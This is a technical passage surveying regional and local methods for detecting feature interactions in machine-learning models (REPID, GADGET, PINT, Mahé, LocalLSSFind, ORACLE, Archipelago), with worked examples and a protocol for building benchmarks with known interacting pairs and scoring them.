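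The split variables are the interaction partners, because if a split on xₖ makes the curves more alike, their shape must have depended on xₖ or on something correlated with it. Each split's importance is the fall in R divided by R for all rows, and a partner's score is the summed importance of all splits that use it.

In one synthetic example, the slope of x₂ is −8, plus 8 if x₁ is positive, plus 16 if x₃ is 0. Herbinger and colleagues fitted a random forest to 500 rows. REPID split first on x₃ and then on x₁, with scores of 0.835 and 0.14, and the four resulting regions removed 97.5% of the differences between curves. The scores would be 0.8 and 0.2 for the generating function, because x₃ contributes 64 to the variance of the slope and x₁ contributes 16. REPID therefore ranked the two variables correctly, and its scores were roughly right.

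### The sign-flip rule by hand

The sign-flip rule, whose output is x₁·x₂ when x₃ = 1 and −x₁·x₂ when x₃ = 0, gave the pair x₁ and x₂ an energy of zero because the two formulas cancel in the average. Suppose all three variables are independent coin flips with values 0 and 1, and x₁ is the variable of interest. There are four equally common kinds of row:

| x₂ | x₃ | Output at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 | Centred curve |
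|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |

With one row of each kind, the mean centred curve is flat and R is 4 × 0.25 = 1. A split on x₂ puts the two flat curves in one group and the two opposite curves in the other. The second group still has an R of 1, so the total doesn't fall. A split on x₃ puts one flat and one sloping curve in each group. Each group then has an R of 0.25, so the total falls to 0.5.

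REPID therefore splits on x₃ first. It then splits each half on x₂, which separates the flat curve from the sloping one and reduces R to zero. The scores are 0.5 for x₃ and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for x₂, so the procedure recovers the partner that the averaged surface does not show.

A similar case occurs in one of REPID's own tests, which has ten variables and 2,000 rows. In this test, x₂ interacts with five other variables, and one term of the function is 2·x₃ if x₁ and x₂ are both positive. Over 30 repetitions with two types of model, REPID found only true partners of x₂. H² usually missed x₁ with one of the model types, which Herbinger and colleagues tentatively attribute to the large main effect of x₁. A simpler explanation is that x₃ averages zero, so averaging over it removes the term from the joint effect of x₁ and x₂. H² for that pair is then zero for the generating function, however large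 the main effect of x₁ is. REPID can detect x₁ once it has split on x₃. However, the test is easier than a real application because the models could learn only the true interactions.

### A switch variable with no visible effect

The search succeeded on the sign-flip rule because the split on x₃ reduced R by itself. If x₁ and x₂ take the values −1 and 1 instead, neither a split on x₂ nor one on x₃ reduces R. The curve of x₁ then rises in half of the rows and falls in the other half, and either split leaves equal numbers of rising and falling curves in each group. Splitting on both variables would reduce R to zero, but a greedy search evaluates one split at a time, so it makes neither.

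This weakness has the same cause as the cancellation in global scores. When the variables are independent, a cut on xₖ can reduce R only if the averaged surface of xₖ and the variable of interest is non-additive. For a binary xₖ, the reduction in R per row and grid value equals the pair's interaction energy. In the 0-and-1 version, the split on x₃ reduces R by 0.5. Dividing this by the four rows and two grid values gives 0.0625, which is the energy of x₁ and x₃.

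REPID can therefore find a hidden partner only after it has found a visible one. In a finite sample, chance differences would break the tie, so REPID could split first on an irrelevant variable as easily as on the switch variable. None of REPID's synthetic tests includes a case where every partner is hidden in this way.

### Several variables at once

REPID produces a different set of regions for each variable of interest. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, which finds one set of regions for several variables. The user chooses the variables of interest and the variables to split on, and the two lists can overlap. For each possible cut, GADGET adds up R over all variables of interest, and it keeps the cut with the lowest total. When there is one variable of interest and all others are available for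 splitting, GADGET is the same as REPID.

If x₃ is on both lists, its own R is zero within any region where it is constant, because its curve can't vary there. In the version of the sign-flip rule with values of −1 and 1, if all three variables are on both lists, a first split on any of them removes a third of the total, and a second split in each half removes the rest. GADGET therefore gets past the point where REPID stops. Its choice of first variable is arbitrary, which is reasonable because all three variables have the same role in the rule, x₁·x₂·(2x₃ − 1).

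GADGET can also use *accumulated local effects* (ALE) or each row's Shapley values instead of individual curves. ALE use the change in a row's prediction across a narrow interval around its actual value, which avoids most impossible combinations of values.

The choice between individual curves, Shapley values and ALE matters when variables are correlated. Herbinger and colleagues tested a function in which the slope of x₁ is 3 when x₃ is positive and −3 otherwise, with 1,000 rows and 30 repetitions at each level of correlation between x₁ and x₃. Up to a correlation of 0.7, all three versions split first on x₃ in every run. At 0.9, with a neural network as the model, the first split was wrongly on x₁ in 30% of runs with individual curves, 3% with Shapley values and none with ALE.

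The likely cause is that full curves include predictions for combinations of x₁ and x₃ that were rare or absent in training. The network's test error was lowest at a correlation of 0.9, where the splits were least reliable, so low test error did not indicate reliable splits.

### Small regions and smooth interactions

Another of GADGET's tests has five regions with different slopes for x₁. The correct tree splits on x₃, then on x₄ or x₅ depending on the side of the first split, and in one branch on x₂. The smallest regions contain an eighth of the 1,000 rows. All versions of GADGET split on x₃ first in every run. When GADGET used individual curves, it made the final split on x₂ in 90% of runs for boosted trees, which had the correct interactions built in, and in 67% for random forests.

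With ALE, GADGET tended to split too often, producing a median of seven regions for boosted trees and nine for forests. With Shapley values, it found the split on x₂ in only 10% of runs unless it recalculated the values within each region. Shapley values divide a joint effect among all the variables involved, so interactions among many variables produce only small differences between rows.

These runs required at least 40 rows per region, so with 1,000 rows, an interaction that holds in 3% of them (30 rows) could not have its own region. Lowering the limit would allow such regions, but their average curves would depend on very few rows.

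Smooth interactions cause a different problem because they have no boundary to find. Take f = x₁·x₂ with x₂ spread evenly between −1 and 1. For x₁, the best first cut is at x₂ = 0 and removes 75% of R. Cutting either half again removes another 9.4%, an eighth of the first gain. With γ = 0.15, a common setting in these tests, the search would stop at two regions and leave a quarter of R. A reader might conclude that the model's behaviour changes abruptly at x₂ = 0, but the slope for x₁ changes gradually across the whole range of x₂.

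### A permutation test for spurious interactions

Before the search for regions begins, GADGET's companion procedure, PINT, tries to exclude variables whose only interactions are false ones that the model learned from correlated data. PINT shuffles the outcomes among the rows, which breaks their link with the variables but keeps the correlations between variables. It then refits the model and calculates R for each variable. After repeating this at least 100 times, PINT keeps a variable if its R in the original model exceeds about 95% of the values from the shuffled data.

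Herbinger and colleagues tested PINT on the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2·x₁·x₂, where x₃ is a noisy copy of x₂, and included an irrelevant variable, x₄. They fitted support vector machines, which are smooth classification or regression models, to 300 or 500 rows of data. PINT nearly always kept x₁ and x₂ and never kept x₃ or x₄. Without PINT, GADGET split on x₃ in every setting and sometimes also on x₄.

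The procedure can still fail if the false interaction is easier to learn than the true one. In one example, the outcome depends on x₁·exp(x₂), and x₃ is almost equal to exp(x₂). The model can learn the simpler product x₁·x₃ instead, and PINT then kept x₃ more often than the intended 5%. Shuffling cannot reveal this mistake because the model does use x₃.

PINT can also exclude a useful split variable. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, it kept only the hour and whether the day was a working day. When Herbinger and colleagues added temperature, splitting on it reduced the differences between the hour effects by a further 15%.

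### Software

*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) is a Python package that makes regional methods easier to use. It implements five kinds of effect curve, including the three in GADGET, with the same type of tree search. It also checks whether a split improves the explanation as a whole. It treats the curves as an additive model and keeps a split only if the regional curves reproduce more of the original model's variance.

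In an example with a neural network for bicycle rentals, one curve per variable reproduces 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Splitting the hour curve by working day, and then by temperature or year, adds 18.7 percentage points. The hour curve has two commuting peaks on working days and one leisure peak on other days. Splitting the temperature curve as well brings the total to 90.2%.

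The package rejects a split of the working-day effect by hour. That split would add 5.5 points on its own, but it captures the same interaction as splitting the hour effect by working day. These percentages measure agreement with the network, not with actual rentals.

The search adds little computing time. With 10,000 rows and five variables, calculating the effects took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds for every method except Shapley values, and finding the regions took another one or two milliseconds.

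### Fitting a model near one row

In *Can I Trust You More?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) proposed an earlier method, Mahé, which finds interactions near a single row instead of dividing the whole data set. Mahé draws artificial rows near the row of interest, records the model's predictions for them, and trains a small neural network on these predictions. It applies Neural Interaction Detection to the network's weights to find the strongest interactions, then adds these one at a time to a linear model of the neighbourhood.

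Because Mahé draws the variables independently, correlations in the original data do not affect the detection step, but some of the artificial rows may be impossible. The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose the sign-flip rule has continuous variables and switches at x₃ = 0.5. For a row with x₃ = 0.9, the formula is x₁·x₂ throughout a neighbourhood that extends 0.3 in each direction. A neighbourhood that extends 0.5 crosses the boundary, so x₃ becomes part of the interaction. Tsang and colleagues recommend tuning the size for each task, but there is no correct size unless one already knows where the boundary is.

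The Mahé paper tested its method on four functions of ten variables, such as 10·x₁·x₂ plus the sum of the others, and explained 20 random points in each of ten trials. Mahé could detect and model the interaction in every type of model tested, unlike the methods it was compared with. But each function used the same formula everywhere, so the test could not show whether Mahé distinguishes one region from another. The paper also acknowledges that the detected interactions are not guaranteed to be correct.

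### Guaranteed recovery from random forests

Vuk and colleagues provide such a guarantee for random forests, on the assumption that the data come from a sum of threshold rules:

E(y | x) = β₀ + β₁·r₁(x) + β₂·r₂(x) + …

Each rule r is a list of conditions, such as "x₁ is at most 0.3 and x₂ is above 0.6". It equals 1 if a row meets all of them and 0 otherwise. A row's true local interactions are the rules that equal 1 for that row. They are *signed*, meaning that each variable has a direction, low or high. This direction is unrelated to the sign of a second difference, and it does not show whether the rule raises or lowers the outcome.

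Their method, LocalLSSFind, records which variables occur together on the paths from the top of a tree to its ends, and which direction each path takes at its first split on each variable. It ignores splits that barely reduce the error. A combination of signed variables has to pass two filters:

- **Global:** it must be common across the forest. On a path that turns left or right at random, k particular directions occur together with a probability of at most about 1/2ᵏ, and the combination must come close to this limit. If a smaller combination already passes, the method discards the larger one.
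- **Local:** it must lie on the path of the explained row in nearly all trees.

Vuk and colleagues prove that, with suitable thresholds, the probability of returning exactly the rules that hold for the row approaches 1 as the data set grows. They assume that the variables are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, that the outcome is bounded, and that no variable appears in two rules. The number of relevant variables must stay fixed, but the number of irrelevant ones can grow. The trees must get deeper as the data set grows, and each must be trained on all rows without resampling. Each split must be chosen from a fixed share of the variables and cannot be very uneven.

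The ban on shared variables excludes most conditional rules. In the running example, the formulas for x₃ = 0 and x₃ = 1 both require x₁ and x₃. Rewriting the function does not help, because all three variables interact and would have to belong to a single rule. A single rule allows only two different outputs, and the example has three (0, 1 and 4). A function that equals 4·x₁·x₂ when x₃ = 1 and zero otherwise would qualify. The guarantee therefore covers an interaction that switches on and off, but not a switch between two formulas that share variables.

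In simulations with 20 variables and one or two rules, the local frequencies were mostly near 1 for rules that held and near 0 for those that did not. Exact tree-based Shapley interaction scores could not separate the two groups, because the departure from additivity can be larger where a rule fails. Each two-variable rule holds if both variables are below 0.707, which happens in half of the rows. The pair's Shapley interaction index is 1 − 0.707 − 0.707 + 0.5 = 0.086 when the rule holds, but 0.5 when both variables are above the threshold. A low rank for a rule that holds is therefore not an error in the index.

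For rules with four variables, adding the local filter sometimes made the ranking worse than using the global frequencies alone, because few training rows share a long path with the explained row. The filter helped consistently only when the global ranking already placed the active rules in its top ten at least 40% of the time. Vuk and colleagues also expect recovery to get worse as the variables become more correlated, a case their proof does not cover.

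## How to build a test with known pairs

To test whether a score identifies the right pairs, a designer writes a generating function, decides which of its variable pairs count as true interactions, and samples data from the function. The function and the list of true pairs both affect the result, sometimes more than the choice of score does.

### The formula

Oh uses eight generating functions of eight variables each, so every test has 28 pairs to rank:

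| Scenario | Generating function | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | x₁ + 2·x₂ + x₃ − x₄ | None |
| Pair | x₁ + x₂ + 5·x₃·x₄ | x₃ and x₄ |
| Suppressor | 2·x₁ − 5·x₁·x₂ + x₃ | x₁ and x₂ |
| Two pairs | 3·x₁·x₂ − 3·x₃·x₄ + x₅ | x₁ and x₂, x₃ and x₄ |
| Exclusive-or | xor(x₁, x₂) + 0.5·x₃ | x₁ and x₂ |
| Three-way | 10·x₁·x₂·x₃ | All pairs among x₁, x₂ and x₃ |
| Conditional | 4·x₁·x₂ if x₅ > 0.5, otherwise x₁ | All pairs among x₁, x₂ and x₅ |
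| Correlated | Same as "Pair" | x₃ and x₄ |

The variables are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in the correlated scenario, where x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of about 0.8. The additive function checks for false alarms. In the suppressor function, raising x₁ increases the output when x₂ is below 0.4 and decreases it when x₂ is higher.

The conditional rule is the hardest to judge. When x₅ exceeds 0.5, x₂ has an average slope of 2, and otherwise it has no effect. The average slope of x₁ is 2 in one half of the data and 1 in the other. From these slopes we can calculate the interaction energy of each pair: 0.083 for x₂ and x₅, 0.028 for x₁ and x₂, and 0.021 for x₁ and x₅. The strongest averaged interaction involves the switch variable, x₅, while x₁ and x₂, which the formula multiplies, have only a third as much energy.

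Oh's *Beyond feature attribution* uses a similar rule, x₁·x₂ if x₅ > 0 and x₁ otherwise. A switch at zero makes sense only if x₅ can be negative. If all the variables are symmetric around zero with a variance of 1, the energies are 0.25 for x₁ and x₂, 0.25 for x₁ and x₅, and zero for x₂ and x₅. The last pair was the strongest in the other version, but its effect averages out here because x₂ raises the output in as many rows as it lowers it. Two tests with very similar rules can therefore have different correct rankings.

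Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, built a benchmark in which the strength of an interaction varies between regions. It has six background variables, X₁ to X₆, and three interventions, A₁ to A₃, each either applied or not. The joint effect of A₁ and A₂ is 0.9·s when X₁ is negative and 1.2·s when X₁ is positive. The joint effect of A₁ and A₃ is 0.45·s·tanh(X₃ + X₅), which changes sign with X₃ + X₅ and averages zero.

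The designer can set s to 0, 1 or 1.8. At s = 0 the effects of the three interventions add up, although each effect still depends on the background variables. Georgiades and Varnava score only single interventions, but the benchmark would also work for pair scores, because the formula gives the exact second difference for every pair of interventions in every row. The data sets for L2X and INVASE, two older methods for selecting relevant variables, also contain a switch variable, but they too test only single variables.

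### The answer key

The single expression for the running example comes from multiplying each formula by a factor that equals 1 where the formula applies and 0 elsewhere:

f = x₃·4·x₁·x₂ + (1 − x₃)·x₁ = x₁ − x₁·x₃ + 4·x₁·x₂·x₃

The only product in the original rule, x₁·x₂, has no term of its own here. The switch variable x₃ shares a term with each of the other two variables. Someone who counted only the two-variable terms would conclude that x₁ and x₃ are the only interacting pair.

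That conclusion depends on how the data record the switch. If a column contains z = 1 − x₃ instead of x₃, the same function becomes 4·x₁·x₂ + x₁·z − 4·x₁·x₂·z, and x₁·x₂ has its own term with a coefficient of 4. The coefficient of a two-variable term is the second difference with all other variables set to zero, so it describes only one region of the function.

There are at least three defensible ways to decide which pairs are true.

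**By formula term.** Two variables form a true pair if they share any term of the single expression, including terms with three or more variables. In the running example, all three pairs count as true pairs, regardless of how the switch is coded in the data. This matches the formal definition of an interaction there, but the rule treats strong and negligible interactions alike.

**By averaged strength**, a pair is true if the square root of its interaction energy exceeds a chosen share of the output's standard deviation. In the running example, this square root is 19.2% of the standard deviation for x₁ and x₃ and 38.5% for each of the other two pairs. All three pairs are therefore true at a 2% threshold, but only two are at 25%. This key suits global scores, but it leaves out interactions that cancel in the average.

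The designer can define true pairs **by region**, holding the switch variable fixed and listing the pairs that interact under the formula that applies there. The pair x₁ and x₂ is true when x₃ = 1, and no pair is true when x₃ = 0. This answer key suits tests of whether a local score describes the formula behind one prediction. It is a bad key for scores that also replace the switch variable. For example, the in-context score of −1 for x₂ and x₃ at (1,1,0) is correct, but this key would count it as an error.

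Oh's results show that the answer key for the conditional scenario can't list x₁ and x₂ as the only true pair. When k-SII scores the true function, its precision at k (the share of true pairs among the k highest-scored pairs, where k is the number of true pairs) averages 1.000 over all the scenarios with interactions. In rows where x₅ is below 0.5, the k-SII score of x₁ and x₂ has size |x₁ − ½|·|x₂ − ½|. The score of x₂ and x₅ has size (x₁ + ½)·|x₂ − ½|, which is always larger. If x₁ and x₂ were the only true pair, k-SII would score a false pair above it in every such row, and the average would be below 1.000.

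Defining the true pairs separately for each region does not produce the perfect result either. In rows where x₅ is above 0.5, the pair x₂ and x₅ still outranks the pair x₁ and x₂ unless x₁ is below 0.25. The perfect result is possible only if all three pairs count as true in every row, including the rows where x₂ has no effect. Oh's test therefore checks whether a score finds the variables involved in the rule, but not whether it detects that x₁ and x₂ interact in only one of the two regions.

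### Labels for interactions that barely exist

The most widely used test functions, F1 to F10, have a key by formula term. Tsang and colleagues assembled them to test Neural Interaction Detection, and later papers reused them. Each function is a sum of terms over ten variables. F5, for example, is

1/(1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + √exp(x₄ + x₅) + |x₆ + x₇| + x₈·x₉·x₁₀.

When a term contains more than two variables, every pair within it counts as true. The ten functions have 104 true pairs in total.

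Gao and Sun measured how strong these pairs are. They took the square root of each pair's interaction energy on the generating function and divided it by the function's standard deviation. The result was below 2% for 40 of the 104 pairs. The weak pairs are very unevenly distributed:

| Function | Variables that share a term | True pairs | Pairs above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1-2-3, 3-5, 7-8-9-10, 2-7 | 11 | 7 |
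| F2 | Same as F1 | 11 | 7 |
| F3 | 1-2, 2-3, 3-4, 4-5-7-8 | 9 | 9 |
| F4 | Same as F3, and 1-4 | 10 | 10 |
| F5 | 1-2-3, 4-5, 6-7, 8-9-10 | 8 | 7 |
| F6 | 1-2, 3-4, 5-6-8, 8-9-10 | 8 | 2 |
| F7 | 1-2, 3-4-6, 4-5-6-7-8, 7-9 | 14 | 3 |
| F8 | 1-2, 3-5-6, 3-4-5-7, 7-8-9 | 12 | 9 |
| F9 | 1-2-3-4-5, 5-6, 6-7-8, 9-10 | 15 | 4 |
| F10 | 1-2, 3-5-7, 4-5, 7-9 | 6 | 6 |

Of the 40 weak pairs, 38 come from splitting a larger term. In F7, for example, the term −1/(1 + (x₄·x₅·x₆·x₇·x₈)²) supplies ten of the 14 true pairs. A product of five numbers between 0 and 1 is usually close to zero, and its square is smaller still, so the term varies little. Its standard deviation is at most 0.017, while F7's is more than 0.9. Even if a single pair produced all of the term's variation, it would stay below 2% of F7's standard deviation.

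The other two weak pairs do not interact at all. The audit used inputs between 0 and 1, so x₆ + x₇ is never negative and the term |x₆ + x₇| in F5 equals x₆ + x₇. For the same reason, max(x₃·x₄ + x₆, 0) in F7 equals x₃·x₄ + x₆, so x₃ and x₆ do not interact.

The labels made more sense for the original data, in which most inputs ranged from −1 to 1, because the interaction then accounts for 80% of the variance of |x₆ + x₇|. But with that range, the variables in another term of F5, x₈·x₉·x₁₀, average zero, so each pair among them has zero energy. When the inputs lie between 0 and 1, all three pairs exceed the 2% threshold. A key for these functions is therefore valid only for the input range used to compute it.

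A method that returned only the 64 stronger pairs would seem to miss 38% of the interactions. Removing the weak pairs from the key makes the test fairer, but the threshold can favour a particular method. Gao and Sun's selection procedure ignores interactions below 2%, the same cut-off as in their audit. They also give results for a 1% threshold and for the full key, so readers can check how much the threshold matters.

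### The true function and the fitted model

Oh tests the score on the generating function, where any errors come from the score itself, and on fitted models, where errors can also come from the model. The fitted models are a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, each trained on 3,000 noisy rows.

A small tree shows why the two levels need separate treatment. Gao and Sun take the additive function a·x₁ + b·x₂, with both variables equal to −1 or 1, and a tree with three end points. The tree splits on x₁ first, and on x₂ only if x₁ = 1. It predicts −a when x₁ = −1, and a − b or a + b when x₁ = 1. The second difference is (a + b) − (a − b) − (−a) + (−a) = 2b. A nonzero score for this pair is correct for the tree, but the key for the generating function lists no true pairs.

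More data will not solve this problem if the model cannot represent the additive function. The designer can instead calculate the fitted model's second differences exhaustively on a small grid and use them as another answer key. A high-scoring pair that interacts in the model but not in the generating function is a modelling error, and one that interacts in neither is a scoring error.

Noise makes fitted models less accurate, but the tests contain little of it. Oh adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which accounts for about 0.5% of the outcome's variance in the conditional scenario. Noise accounts for about 1.2% of the variance in Gao and Sun's main test with interactions, and their version of F1 to F10 has none. Good results on these tests don't show that a score would work when most of the outcome is unpredictable.

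### Controls for false interactions

A test also needs data in which a good score should find no interactions. Oh's additive function is linear, and linear effects are easy for many models to learn. Gao and Sun's additive function, sin x₆ + 0.5·x₇² + 0.5·x₈, is harder because its first two terms are curved. A model that approximates a curve imperfectly can make errors that vary with another variable, and those errors look like interactions.

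Gao and Sun also add irrelevant variables. With 10, 30 or 50 variables in total, there are 45, 435 or 1,225 pairs, while the number of true pairs stays the same. Adding more of them shows whether false pairs become more common simply because there are more pairs.

Correlated variables need their own controls, because inputs can depend on each other without their effects interacting. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, study how much of the outcome's variance variables can predict. One could measure a joint effect by subtracting the shares that two variables predict alone from the share they predict together. For Y = X₁ + X₂ with independent variables of equal variance, this gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the variables are instead normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, each predicts 75% alone because it also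 carries information about the other. The result is then 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 = −0.5, even though the function is still additive.

Dependence can also hide an interaction. König and colleagues add √6·X₁·X₂ to this function and keep the correlation at 0.5. Each variable alone now predicts half of the variance, and both together predict all of it, so the difference is zero again. To separate the interaction from the dependence, they find the additive function that best fits the outcome. The variance that this additive fit cannot capture comes from the interaction, and a second quantity measures the dependence between the main effects. In this example, the interaction contributes 2.7 of the total variance of 10.5, and the dependence subtracts the same amount.

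A designer can tell these influences apart by varying them separately. Four of Gao and Sun's data sets do this:

| | Independent variables | Correlated variables |
|---|---|---|
| **No interaction** | The curved additive function above | Main effects only, with noisy copies of two variables |
| **Interaction** | 1.5·x₀·x₁ + x₂·x₃ + 0.75·x₄·x₅ plus the curved main effects | x₀·x₁ plus small main effects, with noisy copies of x₀ and x₁ |

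The copies have a correlation of 0.9 with the originals. In the data with both interaction and correlation, a model can use a copy in place of its original, which produces three plausible but false pairs: each original with the other's copy, and the two copies with each other. Oh's correlated scenario has a similar problem, since x₁ can stand in for x₃ and appear to interact with x₄. But Oh has no scenario that combines correlated variables with an additive function, so the eight scenarios cannot show whether correlation alone produces false pairs.

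### Measuring the result

Suppose we add an irrelevant variable x₄ to the running example, fit a model, and get these scores:

| Rank | Pair | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ and x₃ | 0.52 |
| 2 | x₁ and x₂ | 0.47 |
| 3 | x₁ and x₄ | 0.13 |
| 4 | x₁ and x₃ | 0.12 |
| 5 | x₂ and x₄ | 0.05 |
| 6 | x₃ and x₄ | 0.02 |

If all pairs among x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true, then k = 3. Two of the three highest-scored pairs are true, so precision at k is 0.667. *Average precision* is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the true pairs. The true pairs are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, so average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.917. Average precision distinguishes a true pair that narrowly misses the top k from one at the bottom of the list.

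*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Here, eight of the nine comparisons between a true and a false pair are correct, which gives 0.889. All three measures depend heavily on the answer key:

| Pairs that count as true | Precision at k | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All pairs among x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 0.667 | 0.917 | 0.889 |
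| Pairs above 25% of the standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but it looks useless under one key and perfect under another. When the key is defined by region, rows where x₃ = 0 have no true pairs, so these measures are undefined there.

AUROC can look very good when most pairs are false. If the example had eight variables and the same single mistake, precision at k would still be 0.667, but AUROC would rise to 0.987, or to 0.9997 with 50 variables. Precision is more informative for someone who will examine only the top of the list. Gao and Sun also report recall at 15, the share of all true pairs that rank in the top 15. This cut-off does not depend on the number of true pairs.

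Ties can also affect average precision at k. In Oh's conditional scenario, the in-context score of x₁ and x₂ is exactly zero when x₅ is below 0.5, the same as for all 25 false pairs. If ties were broken at random, the average precision at k on the true functions would be about 0.98. Oh reports 0.998, probably because the sorting procedure kept tied pairs in their original order, which starts with x₁ and x₂.

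Rankings do not show whether a false pair's score is large enough to matter, so Oh also divides the largest such score by the output's standard deviation. In the small example, this ratio is 0.13/1.30 = 0.10. The ratio is the most useful measure for additive data, where every pair is false and precision at k is undefined.

Oh's *Beyond feature attribution* instead divides the average score of the interacting variables by that of the additive ones. The ratio is 1,952.7 for CBFI and 41.9 for SHAP interaction values. These ratios exaggerate the difference between the methods, because a ratio grows without limit as the additive variables' average score approaches zero. Squaring both SHAP averages would raise their ratio to about 1,756 without changing which average is larger.

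For local scores, *sign agreement* is the share of scores with the correct sign. The correct sign varies between rows. If a function contains c·xᵢ·xⱼ and the variables are independent, the expected second difference is c·(xᵢ − μᵢ)·(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μᵢ and μⱼ are the means. In the pair scenario at x₃ = 0.9 and x₄ = 0.2, the expected second difference is 5·0.4·(−0.3) = −0.6, although the coefficient, 5, is positive. *Beyond feature attribution* gives negative as the expected sign of the interaction in the suppressor function, but by this formula the correct value is positive in half of the rows.

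To measure stability, Oh repeats each explanation ten times with new background rows. The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of a pair's score divided by its mean, and *Kendall's τ* compares the rankings, with 1 for identical order and −1 for reversed order. A stable score can still be wrong. Exact tree scores that draw no random background rows, for example, are the same in every repeat whether or not they are accurate. Repeating the test with new training data is a separate check that also includes variation between fitted models.

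### A compact protocol

1. Choose the formula and the input ranges together. Write conditional rules as a single expression and list every pair that shares a term.
2. Calculate each pair's strength on the generating function, both from the averaged surface and as the average energy of the individual rows' tables. The second calculation catches interactions that cancel in the average.
3. Fix the answer key and any strength threshold before running a method. For local scores, calculate the correct second difference for each test row and state whether the switch variable may change.
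4. Create versions with and without interactions, each with independent and with correlated variables. Include curved main effects, and vary the noise and the number of irrelevant variables.
5. Score the generating function first, then several types of fitted model. Check false pairs against the fitted model's own second differences.
6. Report precision at k and average precision with ties broken at random, the largest false score in standard deviations, and sign agreement for local scores.
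7. Repeat the scoring with new background rows, and repeat the whole test with new training data.

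## How well pair scores recover known pairs

A score that cannot find the true pairs in the generating function is unlikely to find them in a model trained on data from that function. All the scores Oh compares pass this check. Across the seven scenarios with interactions, precision at k is 0.998 for CBFI and 1.000 for k-SII, and both give every false pair a score of zero to three decimal places. H² also ranks every true pair above the false ones.

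In scenarios where a formula gives the correct local score, CBFI has a correlation of 0.991 with that score and always has the right sign. k-SII has a correlation of 0.982 and the right sign 97.6% of the time. CBFI and k-SII have the same expected value for a simple product, so the difference probably comes from sampling, since CBFI used 200 background rows and k-SII used 100.

CBFI's AUROC is 0.990 and k-SII's is 1.000. The conditional rule is enough to explain the gap, because CBFI gives the pair (x₁, x₂) the same zero score as the 25 false pairs whenever x₅ is below 0.5. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC for such a row is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.833. If x₅ is below 0.5 in half the test rows, the average over the seven scenarios is 0.988. Oh's *Beyond feature attribution* describes the same behaviour for its own version of the rule, where the interaction signal is strong when x₅ is positive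 and disappears otherwise.

### A design that guarantees exact recovery

Kim and colleagues test ORACLE on a *two-level factorial design*, in which five variables each take the value −1 or 1. The generating function consists of a constant, five main effects and the products of all ten pairs, a few of which have large coefficients. They prove that if a network reproduces this function at all 32 combinations, ORACLE with two bins per variable recovers every coefficient exactly.

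The proof uses a standard property of such designs, which is that the constant, the variables and their products are all uncorrelated over the 32 combinations. The coefficient of a product is therefore the average of (output × product) over those combinations. For f = 2 + x₁ + 3·x₁·x₂, multiplying by x₁·x₂ gives 2·x₁·x₂ + x₂ + 3. The first two terms average to zero, which leaves the coefficient, 3.

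Kim and colleagues trained networks on this function and compared each method's ranking with the network's own interactions. They report that ORACLE generally ranked the top five pairs better than five approximations of Shapley-type interaction scores did, and that its advantages were largest on this design.

ORACLE's advantage must come mainly from errors in the Shapley approximations, which all ran on a fixed sampling budget, rather than from Shapley scores themselves. When a function contains nothing beyond pair products, the second difference of a pair is the same in every context. The exact Shapley interaction index therefore has the same size as the coefficient in every row, and it would rank the pairs perfectly too. It is also easy to compute here, because five variables have only 32 subsets.

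### Rules that need many variables at once

Sampling errors matter far more when an interaction appears only in rare contexts. When Tsang and colleagues introduced Archipelago in 2020, their tests included rules that apply only if many variables have particular values at once. On these rules, methods that average over subsets of the other variables fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing.

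Suppose the output of a function of 40 variables rises by 1 only if 20 particular variables all have their actual values. For any two of the 20, the second difference is 1 when the other 18 have their actual values and 0 otherwise. If every subset is equally likely, a random context meets this condition on average once in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 draws. A sampler with a realistic number of draws therefore almost always estimates zero for both true and false pairs.

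The Shapley weights help because they favor very large and very small subsets. A context drawn with these weights meets the condition with probability 1/19, so the exact Shapley interaction index is 1/19 for each true pair and zero for each false one, which ranks every true pair above every false one. But computing the index exactly by brute force would require about 275 billion contexts per pair, and a sample of ten contexts would still miss a given true pair more than half the time. The failure therefore comes from estimating the average, although averaging also makes the signal small.

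Archipelago finds all these pairs easily because one of its two contexts keeps every other variable at its actual value, and the second difference there is 1. The test therefore favours the contexts that Archipelago uses. Rules that need a mixture of actual and baseline values would put Archipelago at a disadvantage.

### Accuracy on fitted models

When the scores are computed on a trained model, the model's errors add to those of the score. The table gives Oh's precision at k for each of the three types of fitted model, averaged over the seven scenarios with interactions. The first three scores rank the pairs separately for each explained row, while H² produces one ranking per model.

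| Fitted model | CBFI | k-SII | Exact tree scores | H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 | 0.906 | 1.000 |
| Boosted trees | 0.911 | 0.943 | 0.912 | 0.543 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 | – | 0.152 |

The differences among the local scores disappear when Oh averages each pair's scores over the rows. CBFI, k-SII and the exact tree scores then rank all true pairs first in every scenario and for every model. Their mistakes are limited to individual predictions, so any of the three would work for ranking pairs over the whole data set on these functions.

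Oh finds that CBFI falls behind mainly in two scenarios, the conditional rule and the function with two separate pairs. If all of CBFI's errors were in these two scenarios, we calculate that its average precision there would be 0.62 for the random forest, 0.69 for boosted trees and 0.50 for the neural network. Any errors in other scenarios would mean these averages are higher.

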